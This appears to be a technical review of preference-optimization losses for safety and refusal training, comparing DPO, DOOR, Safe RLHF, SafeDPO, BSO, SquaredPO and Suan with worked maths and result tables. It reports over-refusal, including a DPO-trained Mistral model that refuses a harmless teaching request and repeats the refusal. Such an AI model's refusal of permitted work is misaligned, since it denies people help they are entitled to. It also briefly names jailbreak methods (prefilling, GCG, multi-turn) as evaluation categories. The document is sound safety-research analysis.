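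This mask could work very badly on refusal data. Suppose every chosen response is a 20-token refusal containing "sorry" once, and every rejected response is a 200-token unsafe answer without it. "Sorry" is then 1 in 220 tokens (about 0.45%), so the mask would remove it along with other stock refusal words. Counting token frequencies in ordinary chat data instead would avoid this.

*ConfPO* (2025) instead concentrates on tokens that the model predicts with low confidence, because these tend to have the largest gradients. This is a risk for safety training when the rejected response is unsafe text that the model itself wrote. The model probably predicts many of those tokens confidently, so the method would ignore them.

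Dutulescu and colleagues use gradient-based weights to weaken the penalty on rejected tokens that resemble the chosen response. These weights avoid both problems because they don't depend on frequency or confidence. They are computed once before training, with a small adapter to reduce computation. When β was lowered to make training more aggressive, DPO's scores dropped sharply while their method's kept improving. Part of the reason may be that their method pushes rejected tokens down less overall. It gives every rejected token a weight between 0.27 and 0.73, compared with 1 in DPO, so it roughly doubles the weight ratio as well as shifting the penalty between tokens.

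### Unsafe answers outside the pair

The permitted range guarantees the right direction for two particular texts, and only for a small step. An unsafe answer outside the pair has its own gradient, g_u, and its log-probability changes by about

η × (d_w g_u·g_w − d_l g_u·g_l)

Neither limit on the weight ratio involves g_u. Suppose that in the swapped pair, where g_w = (1, 0.5) and g_l = (3, 0), another unsafe answer has the gradient g_u = (1, 1). With d_l at 1, DPO lowers this answer's log-probability by 1.5 times the learning rate, because the strong push against the logged unsafe answer also lowers this one. At a ratio of 2.7, the refusal rises and the logged unsafe answer falls, as intended, but the other unsafe answer rises by 1.05 times the learning rate, nearly three times as much as the refusal. With a different g_u, rebalancing could just as well have made an unsafe answer rise less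 than it does under DPO.

So even when a pair responds to training as intended, a team can't tell from it whether the model has become safer. The tests of these methods measured chat quality, reasoning and maths, not unsafe answers. Chen and colleagues trained some models on HH-RLHF, which includes harmlessness comparisons, but they reported no refusal rates or other safety scores.

Rebalancing also relies on the existing preference labels. If both responses in a pair are refusals, as in most of the SORRY-Bench data, a ratio inside the permitted range still makes one refusal less likely. In the experiment with that data, filtering the pairs raised refusal rates more than adding an SFT term did.

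## Giving safe and unsafe responses separate targets

A margin loss can be equally low whether the refusal gained probability or only lost less than the unsafe response did. To address this, some methods give each response its own term in the loss, some add labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, and some keep both responses near their probabilities in the reference model. For each method, we can ask whether a low loss limits the probability of the unsafe response in a training pair, and whether anything limits unsafe responses that appear in no training pair.

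### One term for the refusal, one for the unsafe text

Zhao and colleagues, who described DPO's premature gradient saturation, replaced the margin with two separate terms. They call the method dual-objective optimization for refusal (DOOR). Leaving aside a change to the training prompts, its loss for a pair is

−log p(y⁺ | x) − (2/β) log σ( −β log [p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x)] )

The first term is ordinary SFT on the refusal. The second comes from negative preference optimization, a method for making models unlearn specific texts. It depends only on the unsafe response and falls as that response becomes less likely relative to the reference model.

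A training step moves the parameters by

η × [g_w − 2σ(βδ) × g_l]

where δ is the change in the unsafe response's log-probability since the start of training. The upward push on the refusal always has a weight of 1, whereas DPO weakens both pushes as the margin grows. The refusal still gains more slowly as it becomes likely, because the gradients of likely tokens are small. The downward push starts at 1. It fades towards zero as the unsafe text becomes rarer and strengthens towards 2 if that text becomes more likely.

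This matters most when both responses become more likely. Under DPO, a refusal that quickly becomes more likely widens the margin and weakens the push against the unsafe text, even if that text is also becoming more likely. Under DOOR, the push gets stronger in the same situation, but it may not get strong enough. In the two-parameter example where both responses became more likely, the downward push would have to be more than 2.4 times the upward one, but under DOOR it can be at most 2 times.

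The second term also lets a developer check directly whether the logged unsafe response has become less likely. With β at 0.5, the value Zhao and colleagues used, the term equals 2.77 when that response has its original probability and falls below 2.77 when the response becomes less likely. The total loss is less informative because a large increase in the refusal's probability can hide an increase in the unsafe response's probability.

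Unlogged unsafe answers are harder to limit. The SFT term raises the probability of a refusal, which leaves less for all other responses. A refusal with probability 0.95 would leave only 0.05, but a 30-token refusal with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about 0.04, which leaves 0.96. In practice, the SFT term protects by making the opening words of a refusal very likely, but a model can still apologize first and then comply.

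Zhao and colleagues argue that DOOR, unlike DPO, also slightly lowers the model's scores for all responses. In the published loss, this effect is zero at first, when the two pushes are equal, and grows as the unsafe text becomes less likely. It lowers the scores of likely responses most, including other refusals.

### Safety, over-refusal and capability under DOOR

In DOOR's training data, Zhao and colleagues often placed the first few tokens of an unsafe answer after the prompt, and they trained the model to refuse from there. This prepares the model for prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the start of the reply. They also mixed in ordinary helpful examples and gave the loss on these four times the weight of the safety loss.

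A variant, W-DOOR, gives extra weight to the tokens that matter most in a refusal, such as "cannot". It identifies them by comparing the probabilities that a safety-trained model and the reference model assign to each token. At the published setting, a token gets twice the weight if the safety-trained model assigns it 32 times the reference model's probability.

The table shows results after ten passes through the data. The first three columns give the share of attacks that succeeded. HellaSwag tests common-sense reasoning.

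| Model and training | Prefilling | GCG | Multi-turn attacks | XSTest refusals | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 54.7% | 30.7% | 52.1% | 40.9% | 57.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 7.1% | 14.3% | 51.1% | 39.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 52.1% | 45.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 48.9% | 40.7% | 56.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 57.3% |
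| Gemma-2-2B, original | 34.6% | 19.0% | 55.4% | 42.2% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SFT | 1.0% | 15.6% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 51.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, DPO | 6.0% | 14.8% | 44.6% | 43.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B, DOOR | 0.9% | 10.6% | 52.5% | 40.7% | 50.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, W-DOOR | 0.5% | 10.3% | 34.7% | 44.0% | 50.7% |

DOOR beat DPO against prefilling and GCG on both models. Most of the gain against prefilling came from the SFT term and the altered prompts, since SFT on the same kind of data did nearly as well. The separate term for unsafe text helped more against GCG. DOOR made little difference against multi-turn attacks, and on Gemma it did worse than DPO.

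DOOR refused slightly less than DPO on XSTest and kept more of Gemma's accuracy on HellaSwag. Zhao and colleagues present the XSTest figures as refusals of harmless prompts, but rates of about 40% before any training are surprisingly high. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 unsafe ones. If the figures cover both, a model that refused only the unsafe prompts would score 44%, and the differences in this column would be weak evidence about over-refusal.

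### A separate limit on harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates helpfulness from safety when collecting data. Raters ranked each pair of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning no risk in any of 14 categories. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, and the harmlessness data trained a separate cost model.

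If c(y) is the cost of a response, y_a the more harmful response of a pair and y_b the other, the cost model's loss is

−log σ( c(y_a) − c(y_b) ) − log σ( s_a c(y_a) ) − log σ( s_b c(y_b) )

where s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is a margin loss. The other two fix the zero point, so that unsafe responses get positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Suppose y_a is unsafe and y_b is safe. Costs of 1 and −1 give the same margin as costs of 5 and 3, but the full loss is 0.75 in the first case and 3.18 in the second, where the safe response has a positive cost. This removes the freedom to shift both scores together.

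Dai and colleagues first defined the goal as maximizing reward while keeping the cost of every possible answer at or below zero. That is hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Training maximizes the reward minus λ times the cost, and λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. They trained Alpaca-7B this way in three rounds, each using new answers from the current model, and added new attack prompts from the second round on. Human evaluators judged the resulting model more helpful and less harmful.

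The limit applies to answers the model generates, so it covers unsafe answers that did not appear in any training pair, provided the cost model scores them as unsafe. It covers the logged unsafe response in the same way, to the extent that the model still produces it.

Limiting the average cost lets safe answers offset unsafe ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of 10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero although one answer in ten is seriously unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

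Results from Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, suggest that a model can meet a limit on average cost while many of its answers exceed that limit. They added the cost limit to DPO by relabeling the pairs with a reward model and a cost model. On 2,000 test prompts, ordinary DPO had the highest reward of the models they compared, 6.16, and also the highest cost, 12.45. Their preferred model had a reward of 4.26 and an average cost of −0.58, just inside the limit of zero. But its costs had a spread of 16.7, so if they were distributed evenly on both sides of the average, almost half the answers would have exceeded the limit.

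*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the limit. HC-RLHF replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Flipping and discarding pairs

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) returns to the stricter goal of no unsafe answers at all. It differs from the similarly named Safe-DPO in *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024), which is ordinary DPO on safety pairs. If every unsafe response has a reward of minus infinity, the optimal model gives unsafe responses zero probability and divides all the probability among safe ones. This works as long as the reference model gives safe responses at least some minimum probability for every prompt.

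With such rewards, a safe response always beats an unsafe one. SafeDPO therefore swaps the responses in a pair if only the preferred one is unsafe, and discards the pair if both are unsafe. Kim and colleagues then train with DPO, so the method needs no reward model, cost model or newly generated answers.

Discarding pairs with two unsafe answers would remove most of the data sampled from models that readily comply with harmful requests, and the prompts a model handles worst would contribute the fewest pairs.

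SafeDPO also requires a larger margin on mixed pairs, those with one safe and one unsafe response. The loss for such a pair is −log σ(βd − Δ), where d is the growth in the margin, as before, and Δ is a positive number. With Δ at 2, the push starts at 0.88 instead of DPO's 0.5, and it drops to 0.5 only when βd reaches 2. At a β of 0.1, this means the ratio of the two probabilities has grown by a factor of almost 500 million.

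Kim and colleagues proved that Δ doesn't change which models are optimal. An optimal model already has an infinite margin on every mixed pair, and subtracting a finite Δ leaves it infinite. Δ only affects how strongly training widens the margin and for how long.

The proof applies to a loss averaged over comparisons of all possible responses. On a real dataset of about 27,000 pairs, SafeDPO is still a margin loss, so it doesn't limit the probability of unsafe responses, whether or not they appear in the data, even though its ideal solution would rule them all out. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report near-perfect safety in their experiments, but also that the model became more conservative.

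### BSO's criticism of the extra margin

*BSO* (short for Bregman safety optimization) objects that SafeDPO adds its margin as a heuristic instead of deriving it from the goal of training. It starts from a finite penalty C on unsafe responses. For a mixed pair, the best model then satisfies

p(safe) / p(unsafe) = [p₀(safe) / p₀(unsafe)] × odds^(1/β) × exp(C/β)

where "odds" means the odds that a rater finds the safe response more helpful. Suppose the safe response starts out twice as likely as the unsafe one, 20% of raters find it more helpful, β is 1 and C is 5. The odds are 0.25, so the ratio should be 2 × 0.25 × 148, or about 74.

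Training pushes the model's ratios toward these targets. Bregman divergences, a family of distance measures, give a different loss for each choice of convex function. Choosing the logistic function gives exactly SafeDPO, with C in place of Δ. So the criticism applies to the reason for the margin, while *BSO* supports the margin itself.

A second criticism, which matters more in practice, is that SafeDPO limits a mixed pair to twice the influence of a new pair with two safe responses, because the push can't exceed 1. *BSO* recommends a function that lets the influence grow further. With C at 2 and the setting λ at 0.2, a mixed pair starts with 5.8 times the influence of a safe pair, compared with 1.8 times under SafeDPO.

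Under the published formula, the push grows again once the margin is large, whereas under DPO and SafeDPO it fades. When βd exceeds C by 10, the push is 3.7 times that on a new safe pair. After the swapping step, which *BSO* also uses, the safe response is labeled as preferred in every mixed pair, so no opposing labels hold the margin at its target. The loss can keep falling indefinitely, and the probability of the unsafe response can fall with it, possibly along with that of the safe one.

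In tests on Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, BSO scored higher than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on helpfulness and on the share of harmless answers, as judged by public reward and cost models. On the Qwen model, harmlessness was best with C at 30 and dropped at 40 and above, and helpfulness and harmlessness both collapsed when λ reached 0.6. Taken literally, a C of 30 would give mixed pairs about 10¹⁵ times the influence of safe pairs at the start of training, so the training software presumably limits it.

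Every loss in this family multiplies the same difference, g_w − g_l, by a positive number. The safety labels change how far a pair moves the parameters but not the direction. So for a single small step, each response's likelihood rises or falls exactly when it would under DPO.

### Holding both responses near the reference model

SquaredPO, which Pipano and colleagues designed to resist displacement, changes how the loss treats each response. If t is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, DPO compares log t for the two responses, and SquaredPO compares (log t)/t:

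−log σ( β × [ (log t_w)/t_w − (log t_l)/t_l ] )

Dividing by t increases the effect of a falling probability. A chosen response at a tenth of its reference probability contributes −2.3 in DPO and −23 in SquaredPO, before multiplying by β.

Suan, by Cherednichenko and Klypa, keeps a margin term but adds a penalty for moving either response:

−log σ(m + τ) + β × [ log cosh(½ log t_w) + log cosh(½ log t_l) ]

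Here m is the model's own margin and τ is a positive number. The paper uses τ = 1 and β = 0.1. Log cosh is zero at zero and grows as its input moves away from zero in either direction, so the penalty is smallest when both probabilities match the reference model.

The table shows four losses applied to the refusal and the logged unsafe response from the first section, which start at 0.20 and 0.10. The three trained models have the same ratio of 8. DPO and SquaredPO use β = 1, and the other two use their published settings.

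| | DPO | DOOR | SquaredPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.69 | 4.38 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Refusal up, unsafe text down | 0.22 | 3.06 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Both down | 0.22 | 3.62 | Almost 0 | 0.11 |
| Both up | 0.22 | 3.00 | 0.58 | 0.07 |

Suan's loss is lowest for the outcome a developer wants. SquaredPO's is lowest when both responses become less likely, because the tenfold fall in the unsafe response's probability outweighs everything else. This is consistent with Pipano and colleagues' proof that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, since they don't claim it is sufficient.

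SquaredPO probably reduces displacement by stopping early. With β at 0.01, the value used in its experiments, it has almost stopped pushing once the rejected response has become 300 times less likely and the chosen response's probability hasn't changed. At that point, DPO is still pushing almost as hard as it did at the start.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on Reddit summaries for four passes, the chosen responses became less likely under both methods, but their likelihood fell much less under SquaredPO than under DPO. Of the chosen responses whose likelihood fell in the first pass, 99.6% kept becoming less likely in every later pass under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. After four passes, DPO's summaries beat the original model's only 34.7% of the time. SquaredPO's did so 51.0% of the time, which suggests that it had improved the summaries very little.

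Pipano and colleagues did not test refusals, and the formula gives two reasons for caution. First, (log t)/t peaks when t is about 2.7, so once a refusal is more than 2.7 times as likely as in the reference model, the loss starts to push it back down. This would be a serious obstacle for a model whose refusals start at one in a billion. Second, the loss would slightly push up an unsafe response that became more than 2.7 times as likely. SquaredPO therefore doesn't reliably limit the logged unsafe response.

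Suan limits any rise in the unsafe response's probability, since a rise increases both parts of the loss. But the penalty also pulls that probability back up after it has fallen. At the published settings, this pull can cancel the downward push once the refusal is about seven times likelier than the unsafe text. If the two responses in the example could move independently, training would settle with the refusal at about 0.55 and the unsafe text at about 0.036, roughly a third of its starting value. That target is reasonable for a mediocre chat answer but high for burglary instructions.

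The model may also learn little from a short refusal under Suan. The refusal often has a far higher log-probability than a long unsafe answer simply because it has fewer tokens. The margin term has no reference model to correct for this, so it can treat such a pair as already learned.

Neither SquaredPO nor Suan limits unlogged unsafe answers, because both measure distance from the reference model only on the two responses in the pair.

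### Suan compared with DPO, IPO and SafeDPO

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the methods on eight open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They started with versions that had no chat training, used SFT to teach them to follow instructions, and then trained them for one pass on safety preferences from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table averages the results over the eight models. They measured attack success on four sets of malicious requests, over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench, and knowledge on MMLU. A judge model scored answer quality from 1 to 5 on three chat benchmarks.

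| Training | Attack success rate | Over-refusal | Answer quality | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 41.8% | 3.0% | 4.05 | 59.0% |
| DPO | 6.1% | 28.5% | 3.69 | 54.6% |
| IPO | 26.1% | 5.6% | 3.98 | 58.3% |
| SafeDPO | 3.6% | 19.2% | 2.70 | 49.9% |
| Suan | 11.7% | 5.7% | 4.16 | 57.7% |

DPO and SafeDPO were the safest, but they refused many harmless requests and gave worse answers. Suan let through about twice as many malicious requests as DPO but refused a fifth as many harmless ones.

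SafeDPO appeared safer partly because it damaged the model, and a model that writes nonsense rarely gives usable instructions. Gemma-2's accuracy on MMLU fell from 64% to 33% after SafeDPO training. Cherednichenko and Klypa mark several of the method's attack results as uninformative because the answers had become so poor.

The comparison also favours Suan somewhat. Its settings came from tests on Llama-3.1 that used three of the same benchmarks, while the other methods ran with the default settings from their own papers. Most of the malicious requests were plain, and Cherednichenko and Klypa leave stronger attacks to future work.

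On Gemma-2, DPO and SafeDPO caused severe displacement, while Suan kept the preferred responses much closer to their reference probabilities. DPO was still safer than Suan, with an average attack success rate of 8% compared with 16%. The rate after SFT was 44%.

So displacement doesn't always harm safety. On SORRY-Bench, the probability lost by refusals went to compliance. Here it probably went mostly to other refusals, which would explain why models trained with DPO also declined harmless requests. In one example that fits this account, a Mistral model trained with DPO refused to explain how to make a harmless virtual virus for teaching, then repeated its refusal word for word. But nobody measured which responses gained probability in these runs.

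It is also uncertain how much displacement contributed to the over-refusal. Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute Suan's low over-refusal rate to its penalty for drifting from the reference model. But Gemma-2, the only model for which they show preferred responses becoming less likely, had the least over-refusal of the eight models under DPO, at 14% on XSTest and 11% on OR-Bench. Measuring the change in likelihood on the other seven would show whether models with more displacement also refuse more harmless requests.
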